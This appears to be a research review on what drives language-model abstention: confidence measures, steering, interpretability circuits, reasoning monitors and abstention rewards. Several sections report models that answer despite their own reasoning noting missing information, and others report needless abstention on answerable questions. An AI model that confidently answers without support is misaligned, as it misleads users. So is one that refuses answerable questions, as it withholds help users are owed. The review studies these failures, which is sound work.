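The weak result for difficulty matters for the larger claim that models decline hard questions. The team measured difficulty by running GPT-4o on each question 20 times, with the options in different orders, and counting how often it was right. By this measure, difficulty had a pseudo-R² between 0.011 and 0.026 in all four models. According to the fitted curve for Qwen, it would abstain 56% of the time on questions that GPT-4o never got right and 37% of the time on those it always got right. (GPT-4o's difficulty is an imperfect stand-in for Qwen's own.)

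The models were also poor at choosing which answers to withhold. In the table below, the last two columns follow from the published shares. The last assumes that a model would have given the same answer in both phases, which was usually but not always the case:

| Model | Right with no option to abstain | Abstained | Right, among answers given | Right, among answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
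| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 59% |

(The paper gives slightly higher accuracy for the answers Gemma and Qwen gave, 60.5% and 73.1%, but these don't match its own counts.)

GPT-4o withheld 56.6% of its answers, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Using a fixed threshold on its token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold would probably have worked much better. If confidence had bell-shaped distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 would imply about 80% accuracy at the same abstention rate. GPT-4o's token probabilities therefore contained information about its errors that its abstentions largely did not reflect.

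### Activation steering

In the third phase, the team edited the internal workings of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to test whether low confidence causes abstention.

As a model processes text, each layer of the network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations while the model runs:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

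where $\mathbf{r}$ is the original list, $\mathbf{v}$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength. If the vector corresponds to some internal property, adding it should make the model behave as if it had more of that property, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

To find a steering vector for confidence, the team selected 50 questions from phase two that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the high-confidence group, the best real option was much more probable than the option to abstain. On the other 25, the low-confidence group, the difference was small. The team subtracted the average activation on the low-confidence group from the average on the high-confidence group, scaled the result to 3% of the usual size of the activations, and multiplied it by a strength of up to 2.

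They then steered Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These are averages over runs that each steered a single layer, from layer 30 to layer 40.

Gemma answered 33.5% of questions under low-confidence steering and 93% under high-confidence steering, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If the questions it answered under low-confidence steering were a subset of those it answered under high-confidence steering, about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were only a little less accurate than the ones it gave.

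The team also asked how steering produced this effect. It could have moved probability from the abstain option to the real options, or it could have changed Gemma's rule for abstaining, so that the model abstained more or less often at the same confidence. Using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible pathways, the team attributed 67% of the effect to the redistribution of confidence and 26% to a change in the rule.

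The 67% is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every real option. The analysis measured redistributed confidence as the change in the difference between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable real option. This measure was bound to explain much of the change in abstention, whatever the steering vector represented.

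How the vector was built raises a similar problem. The team chose the two groups of questions partly by the probability of the option to abstain, which averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence one. The vector may therefore represent a tendency to choose that option as well as doubt about the other four. The team built it this way because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from.

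A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), largely answers this objection. Kumaran took activations from Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. He built one steering vector from answers with high and low token probability, and another from answers with high and low verbal confidence. After he removed the component the two vectors shared, each still changed how often the model abstained. A signal unrelated to choosing a fifth option can therefore affect abstention, at least in this model.

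### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the team told each model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, answer if this was above a stated threshold, and otherwise abstain by asking another model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Kalai and colleagues propose similar instructions for ordinary benchmarks, so the results also indicate how well their proposal would work.

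Abstention rose with the threshold, as it should. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding phase-one confidence raised it to 0.241. The team used phase-one confidence because phase-four confidence already reflected the decision. Phase-four confidence correlated with abstention at −0.91, while the threshold correlated at only 0.11 in that comparison.

A model that followed the instructions perfectly, and whose measured confidence was right, would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. GPT-4o's fitted indifference point was instead at a threshold of

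$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

with both confidence and threshold in percent. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was 46%, though it should have answered. At a confidence of 60%, this happened at a threshold of only about 10%. The other models deviated in different ways:

| Model | Weight on confidence (ideal: 1) | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence (ideal: 80%) |
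|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |

DeepSeek came closest to the ideal on average, but its decisions were the least sharp. At a confidence of 80%, the fitted curve gives it a 13% chance of abstaining when the threshold is 0%, where it should never abstain, and only a 65% chance when the threshold is 100%, where it should always abstain.

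Raising the confidence threshold by ten points raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about one percentage point. A user who asks for answers only above 90% confidence will therefore get fewer answers, but shouldn't expect 90% of them to be right.

### Raw probabilities and temperature scaling

Confidence predicted abstention much better after temperature scaling. For GPT-4o in phase two, difficulty and the other control variables alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.044. Adding raw probability raised this by 0.019, to 0.063, while adding scaled confidence instead raised it by 0.109, to 0.153. For DeepSeek, whose raw probabilities were even more extreme, the increases were 0.009 and 0.157.

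*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* interprets this as a sign that scaled confidence is a better measure of the model's internal confidence. But temperature scaling uses the same logits and barely changes the order of the answers, so it's unclear where any additional information would come from.

A simpler explanation is that scaling spreads the confidence values out. Suppose GPT-4o gives its answer a raw probability of 0.98 on one question and 0.999 on another, with the remaining probability on a single alternative each time. A temperature of 4.1 turns these into about 0.72 and 0.84. The logistic curve assumes that equal steps in confidence have equal effects on the log-odds of abstaining, so it can separate the two questions much better when the gap is 0.12 than when it is 0.019.

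The team tried to rule this out by standardising both measures (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation). Standardising can't rule it out, because a logistic regression fits equally well after any such linear change. Comparing the AUROC of the two measures for abstention would be a better test, since AUROC depends only on the order of the values.

This also affects how researchers should test perplexity. The perplexity of a single-token answer is one divided by its raw probability, so perplexities of 1.001 and 1.02 could correspond to quite different chances of abstaining. A researcher who fits a straight line to raw perplexity might find almost no relation even if the order of the values were informative.

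### Verbal confidence

After each answer in phase one, the team showed the model the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability.

Yet verbal confidence predicted abstention about as well as scaled token probability did. For GPT-4o, verbal confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.148 with the control variables, compared with 0.153 for scaled token probability, and using both measures raised it to 0.215. Each measure added information to the other in all four models, and the two correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Verbal confidence still predicted abstention after the ratings were recalibrated.

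A measure barely related to correctness predicts abstention surprisingly well. If models abstained only because an answer was probably wrong, the measure that best detects errors should also best predict abstention.

Kumaran examined this in his follow-up with four models that answered directly and four that reasoned first. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a further decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. For each measure of confidence, he compared how well it predicted that choice with how well it predicted correctness:

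$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For verbal confidence, the average difference was 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. For token probability, it was close to zero.

Verbal confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contains only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model roughly estimates the probability that its answer is right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.5. The estimate then predicts abstention perfectly, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model can judge its own answers.

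In the models that answered directly, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance level, with a median AUROC of 0.49. He concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, which need not depend on whether the answer is right.

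In Gemma 4, readiness to abstain was detectable before the model had the option to. A simple classifier trained on activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

The design of the experiment may exaggerate the link, though. For both the rating and the later decision, the model was shown its own answer and asked to judge it, while token probability was taken from when the model first answered. Two judgments made in such similar circumstances could agree for reasons unrelated to the facts, such as how plausible the answer looks.

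The results for token probability are more useful for the claim about perplexity. Across 23 combinations, token probability's AUROC for predicting abstention rose almost one for one with its AUROC for detecting errors. If the same pattern holds for other scores based on token probabilities, a score that can't detect errors is unlikely to predict abstention.

In the reasoning models, token probability contributed almost nothing to predicting abstention. The probability of the final answer is nearly always close to 1 once the reasoning is complete, so on two datasets Kumaran cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asked for the model's current answer. Verbal confidence still accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in abstention that it and token probability together explained.

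### How much the prompt explains

In phase two, the team told the models to be very careful, that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. These instructions probably raised the abstention rate a good deal. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *I-CALM* that current models often fail to abstain on factual questions with verifiable answers, so GPT-4o's 56.6% abstention rate is not a good guide to its ordinary behaviour.

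Every question came with the same instructions, so they can't explain why GPT-4o abstained more on some questions than on others. But they do make the abstentions harder to interpret. A model may have chosen the fifth option because it classified all four answers as wrong, not because it was uncertain which was correct. Confidence still predicted abstention in phase four, which didn't include the false warning, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

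Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue from ten experimental settings that offering a model the option to abstain can also trigger abstention, even when the model is able to answer. They report that correct answers often remain in the reasoning and the middle layers, and that later layers override them. The effect emerges during instruction tuning, grows with the difficulty of the problem and is weaker in larger models. Because confidence also usually falls on harder problems, the effect is difficult to separate from real uncertainty.

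Kumaran's follow-up included a neutral prompt without the cautionary wording. Models abstained less often, but the contrast between verbal confidence and token probability remained, which rules out the wording as its cause. However, the neutral prompt still explicitly gave the model the choice to abstain, which ordinary users' prompts rarely do.

The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. The team tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase two. This is understandable, since so few abstentions make it hard to estimate how they depend on confidence. But Llama received the same cautious instructions as the other models and still answered 96% of the questions, so it must have answered nearly all those on which its confidence was low.

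Gemma needed a different prompt in phase four. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The team had another model write 20 paraphrases and picked the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Selecting a prompt this way practically guarantees that abstention will rise with the threshold, but not that it will depend on confidence. With the new prompt, adding confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² only from 0.342 to 0.368.

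Other behaviour may follow confidence even less closely. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that models often bet against their stated confidence, skipped web searches when their confidence was low, and responded to users' challenges by defending doubtful answers and giving up confident ones. These results suggest that a model may report low confidence without acting cautiously, though they don't concern abstention directly.

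### Whether perplexity itself predicts abstention

No published study appears to test whether the perplexity of a question or of a free-text answer predicts abstention by the model itself. The closest evidence comes from special cases.

Because the answers were single tokens, ranking them by the raw probability in phase two is the same as ranking them by answer perplexity in reverse. Answer perplexity therefore probably predicts abstention to some extent for one-token answers, even though raw probability added only 0.019 to GPT-4o's pseudo-R². The relation could be weaker still for longer answers.

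Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Because the answers were free text, he computed a single score from the log-probabilities of the generated answer and corrected it by Platt scaling. It is unclear from the description whether the score is an average over tokens, as perplexity requires. This was one of the seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset with usable probabilities, and in most of them token probability improved the prediction of abstention by a negligible amount.

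The nearest evidence on input perplexity comes from Gemma 4's activations at the end of a question, before it had seen the options. A classifier trained on them predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.68 at best, compared with 0.94 just after the answer. For correctness, the AUROC was 0.53. Input perplexity isn't a function of these activations, so it could in principle score above 0.68. But it would probably do worse, because the classifier was trained specifically to predict abstention, while perplexity is a single number that also reflects spelling and rare words.

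To test this properly, researchers would have to repeat the first two phases with free-text answers and neutral instructions, using the perplexity of each question and answer as predictors. They would also need a reliable way to recognise abstention in ordinary prose. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which looks for the mechanism that makes models answer instead of abstaining, uses a list of 17 opening tokens such as "Insufficient" and "Unable", and human annotators checked the responses that began with them.

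Researchers could run this test today on any open-weight model. Closed models are harder to test. OpenAI's interface returned the option probabilities for GPT-4o, but Kumaran reached Gemini 3 Flash through an internal Google service. He notes that many widely deployed models don't expose their probabilities, leaving verbal confidence as the only available measure. The services he used for two open models, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B, also didn't return suitable probabilities, although anyone with enough hardware could run those models and read the values directly.

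Researchers also can't compute input perplexity from the answer's probabilities alone, because it requires the probability of every token in the user's question. To repeat Kumaran's method on a reasoning model, they would need access to the full reasoning so that they could cut it off before the final answer.

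## Why models answer despite internal signs that they should not

Confidence explained only a modest part of GPT-4o's decisions to abstain. Studies of models' activations suggest two reasons. Some models abstain based on whether the name in a question is familiar, which isn't the same as being sure of the answer. Many models also answer even when their activations indicate that the question has no answer.

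### A default response that familiar names switch off

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's open Gemma 2 models process familiar and unfamiliar names. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can identify.

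The researchers prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. Some features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

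They then added these features to the activations of the chat models while asking 100 questions about unknown names. Gemma 2 2B abstained almost every time when the unknown-name feature was added. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it abstain much less often, while adding the known-name feature had only a slight effect. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice the size of the activations they changed, so the experiment shows more about what the features can do when added at high strength than about what they do in ordinary use.

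The autoencoder's training data came from the base model, yet its features changed how often the chat model abstained. This suggests that pretraining produced a signal for familiar names and that later training connected it to abstention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of the model out of interpretable features and worked out which features strengthened or weakened others. In one test, they asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model continued the sentence with "Pickleball" when the prompt lacked the chat format, but with the chat format it apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him.

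The apology came from "can't answer" features, which the chat format activates whatever the question, so the model declines by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to respond. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave responses such as "Underspecified".

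This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because of his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain. The model abstained without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

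The evidence for this account is limited. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published cases where it worked. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. One intervention, activating the unknown-name features, didn't make the model abstain on the question about Jordan.

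### Familiarity without knowledge

If familiarity controls abstention, perplexity can fail to predict it, because a model may answer when perplexity is high and abstain when it is low. For example, a model asked to name a famous footballer's first teacher may spread its probability over many names, so its answer would have high perplexity, but the footballer's familiar name keeps it from abstaining. If asked for the nationality of an unknown person with a typically Polish name, the model can confidently guess "Polish" and would probably be right, but it may abstain because the name is unfamiliar.

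Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature related to errors rather than names. They searched the activations of Gemma 2B's chat version just before it answered, excluding questions it declined to answer. The feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. The model's activations therefore gave some indication that an answer would be wrong before the model gave it.

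A familiarity signal leads to abstention in some models but not others. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier trained on activations at the end of the question separated real names from invented ones in every family. But only Gemma-4-12B abstained without special instructions. Qwen3-14B answered confidently throughout, although only 16% of its answers were right even for the tenth of names with the most Wikipedia views.

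In Gemma-4-12B, steering the familiarity signal towards unfamiliarity at a single layer raised the abstention rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero, though both tests used small sets of names. Without steering, familiarity was a weak predictor of which unknown athletes the model declined to describe (AUROC about 0.6). Activations in later layers predicted this much better, so the model must combine familiarity with other information before it responds.

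### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* studies this later stage of the decision by testing ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, others come with a passage that lacks the answer, and the rest need several steps of reasoning but are missing one of the supporting documents.

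Before the model writes anything, the researchers compare two possible opening tokens. One is the most probable token that would begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient", and the other is the most probable of all the remaining tokens. They define the commit-abstain margin as the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{answer}}(x)}{p_{\text{abstain}}(x)}$$

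The right-hand side follows from the softmax, because the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its leading answering token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstaining token.

The sign of the margin agreed with the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. Because the models always chose the most probable token, a response opened with an abstaining token exactly when the margin was negative. The agreement therefore shows only that the opening token nearly always indicates what kind of response will follow.

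The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811 and a range from 0.640 for Llama 3B on one dataset to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on another. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% for Qwen 9B and 41% for Gemma 4B).

Although the margin comes from token probabilities, it isn't a form of perplexity. Perplexity uses only the tokens that the model reads or produces, so it doesn't show how probable an abstention was. Three invented questions illustrate the difference:

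| Leading answering token | Leading abstaining token | Margin | Perplexity of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The margin's close match with behaviour is not evidence that answer perplexity predicts abstention. The first two questions have the same margin but different perplexities. The last two have the same perplexity, but the model comes much closer to abstaining on one of them. The first token is also often routine phrasing that contains none of the answer.

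### Early commitment and late correction

The researchers next looked for the parts of each network that determine the margin. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token's activations separately. To a good approximation, the margin is a sum of contributions from all these components. The researchers gave each component a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and adjusted the gates in three steps while leaving the model's weights alone:

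1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, continue with added pressure to open every gate. Label the components whose gates stay closed "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the result of the first step and continue with added pressure to close every gate. Label the components whose gates stay open "commitment-promoting".

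Components whose gates simply follow the pressure are irrelevant to the margin. The rest form the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

Components that promote commitment to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The total then fell sharply when the model abstained. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome. The paper concludes that models answer because the correction comes late and is often too weak.

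Experiments that strengthened the components support this. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to 3 reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying by 1,000 didn't eliminate answers to these questions. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by 10 nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

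When the commitment-promoting components were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%, the reverse of what the components' name suggests. The method selects components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, which does not necessarily match their overall effect on whether the model answers. The commitment-promoting components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so it is too simple to divide components into a group that promotes answering and a group that promotes abstaining.

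The circuit was still useful for deciding when to abstain. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether a question was answerable from each component's contribution. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components was right about 69% of the time, hardly better than the margin. But an existing method that uses a model's full activations averaged about 79%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on locating the circuit.

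All of this training required questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable. The paper doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, which confidence scores are usually meant to detect. The main analysis covers models only up to 14 billion parameters. In a partial check on two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, the small network outperformed the margin by 6.3 points on average. Frontier models are probably much larger, and nobody has shown that they have the same circuit.

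### Reasoning models that notice missing information

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning sometimes mentions that necessary information is missing, yet the model answers anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on problems that lacked a necessary detail, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's reasoning mentioned it on 45.3% of the questions, but the model abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Each model therefore answered about 60% of the questions on which its reasoning had mentioned the missing information.

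Gu and colleagues used a method called Judge-Then-Solve to train the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The model first lists what the question provides, then writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. They taught the format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, appropriate abstentions and responses that matched the initial judgment. They deducted a point for a needless abstention but nothing for a wrong answer to an answerable question.

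They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on similar problems and with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information:

| Model and method | Noted missing information | Abstained | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
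| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

With Judge-Then-Solve, the models abstained on more than 99% of the questions on which they noted missing information. This is close to what the format requires, since a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop. Qwen still failed to notice the missing information on more than a quarter of the questions, and requiring a model to act on its judgment does not help in those cases.

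Judge-Then-Solve also made DeepSeek abstain on 7.6% of answerable questions and Qwen on 5.3%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users leave out information. If losing a right answer is as bad as giving an unsupported one, the method beats the original models once about 7% of questions lack information, but for Qwen it beats ordinary reinforcement learning only once about 23% do.

Gu and colleagues also measured the average entropy of the models' token predictions on questions with missing information. It was 0.36 for the original model, 0.39 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.63 after Judge-Then-Solve. They suggest that Judge-Then-Solve preserves uncertainty about the missing details and uses it to trigger abstention. The entropy may also differ because the models wrote different kinds of text. The original models' responses averaged more than 2,600 tokens, probably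 including many routine calculations with low entropy, while responses after Judge-Then-Solve were about 350 tokens long and mostly discussed what the question lacked.

Ordinary reinforcement learning roughly tripled the abstention rate in both models but barely changed their average entropy. A model can therefore abstain much more often without its token probabilities becoming much less certain on average.

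### Stopping the reasoning early

An engineer can monitor a model's reasoning and stop it when signs of uncertainty accumulate, without retraining the model. This is a form of selective prediction. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor around 102 words and phrases, such as "impossible to determine". They found these by comparing models' reasoning on solvable school mathematics problems with their reasoning on versions with information removed.

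Every 250 tokens, the program divides the number of these phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. The engineer records the highest value this ratio reaches on each of a set of solvable problems, then uses those values to set the threshold as in conformal abstention, aiming for a false-stop rate of 5%. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of unanswerable questions.

Xie and colleagues also applied the same procedure to two signals derived from the model's probabilities. One was the entropy over possible answers, and the other was a confidence score called DEER. In the table, the left-hand figure in each cell is the share of solvable problems that the program stopped, and the right-hand figure is the share of unsolvable ones. These are averages over the models tested on four sets of mathematics problems:

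| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty phrases | 5% / 71% | 6% / 49% | 3% / 73% | 3% / 75% |
| Entropy over answers | 5% / 45% | 1% / 15% | 19% / 55% | 3% / 15% |
| DEER confidence | 5% / 37% | 2% / 19% | 17% / 62% | 20% / 53% |

Without the program, the models abstained on fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems in each set. The phrases worked better than the probabilities even on GSM-MC, whose problems came from the same source as those used to set the threshold. On the other sets, the probability signals sometimes caused far more false stops than intended. Entropy stayed within the intended limit for false stops on MMLU, but it stopped only 15% of the unsolvable problems there.

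Stopping early also saved 41% to 70% of the tokens the models would have used on unsolvable problems. But the program can't help when the reasoning contains no sign of doubt, or when it ends before the first check at 250 tokens, as often happened on UMWP. Stopping also only ends the reasoning, so the engineer still has to decide whether the system should then decline, ask the user for the missing detail or summarise what it has found.

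### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge, if the reward treats an abstention differently from a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose a share $r$ of the responses are right, a share $w$ are wrong and the rest abstain. With three reward levels, the average is $r - w$. An abstention scores 0, so the training encourages it only if

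$$w > r$$

The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. This is equivalent to applying a threshold of 0.5 to the model's actual success rate instead of its confidence. With the two-level reward, an abstention scores −1, which can never be above the average.

Wei and colleagues tested two models on four sets of factual questions. They also tested R-Tuning, which here meant training a model to write "I don't know" on questions where all 256 of its sampled answers were wrong. The table gives averages for the version without access to retrieved documents. The abstention rates follow from the other two columns:

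| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two-level reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 1% |
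| Qwen 2.5 7B, three-level reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 69% |

The two-level reward practically eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two-thirds for Llama and four-fifths for Qwen, but it also reduced right answers by 5.7 percentage points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. If the two-level versions show what each model could have got right by always answering, only about 12% of the answers Llama withheld would have been right, and about 15% of Qwen's. Both models were therefore fairly good at choosing what to withhold, although the questions were so hard that most withheld answers would have been wrong even if chosen at random.

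*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for each question, using the sampled responses to measure the model's confidence. Their method preserved accuracy and beat a fixed three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half, so the simpler reward may be nearly as good.

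### How confidence and familiarity can both matter

Models abstain more when their confidence is low. This finding is compatible with a mechanism based on familiarity, partly because confidence and familiarity usually fall together. A model has seen less text about an obscure person, so the name is less familiar and the model is less confident in its answer.

The steering experiments don't fully separate a model's confidence in its answer from its familiarity with the subject. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature, attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name gave the name less weight. The intervention may therefore have lowered the model's confidence in its answer as well as the name's familiarity. The vector that changed abstention in Gemma 3 came from questions on which the model had high or low confidence, and those questions may also have differed in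 how familiar their subjects were.

The format of the question probably matters too. In Kumaran's multiple-choice tests, confidence outweighed a rough measure of how well known the subject was, but the model compared every option in choosing a single token. In free text, a model often has to begin an answer or an apology before it has produced the fact, and familiarity may have more influence then.

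Training can change how much each signal affects whether a model abstains. Examples in which a chatbot declines to discuss unknown people could teach a model to abstain because a name is unfamiliar. A three-level reward instead encourages abstention on any question the model tends to get wrong, including questions about famous people. This should strengthen the link between confidence and abstention, although none of these studies measured answer perplexity before and after this kind of training.

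A direct test would ask the model for obscure facts about famous people and easily guessed facts about obscure people, with answers in free text. If confidence controls abstention, the model should abstain mostly on the questions about famous people. If familiarity controls it, the model should abstain mostly on the questions about obscure people, even though its answers to those would have lower perplexity.

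## Whether the signals survive on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test a model on questions from the same source as the data they used to tune it or to set a confidence threshold, but users' questions can come from anywhere. Token probabilities predict errors less reliably when the inputs differ from that data. The loss of reliability depends on how the inputs differ, and on whether the confidence values must be accurate or only rank right answers above wrong ones.

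### Kinds of distribution shift

Text can differ from a model's training data in topic, style, language or task. A question with a familiar subject and wording can also depend on a fact the model never learned.

*To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022), which studies how question-answering systems adapt to new domains, sorts shifts by comparing two distributions. One is $p(x)$, which describes the inputs, and the other is $p(y \mid x)$, which describes the right answers to a given input. With subscripts $s$ for the source data and $t$ for the new data, covariate shift means that

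$$p_s(x) \neq p_t(x), \qquad p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, the questions change, but any given question keeps its answer. In label shift, the questions stay the same and their answers change, and in full shift both change. An election that brings in a new prime minister causes label shift for the question "Who is the prime minister?" The model and the question are the same before and after the election, so perplexity, confidence and any other score computed from the model alone are also the same and can't detect that the model's answer has become wrong.

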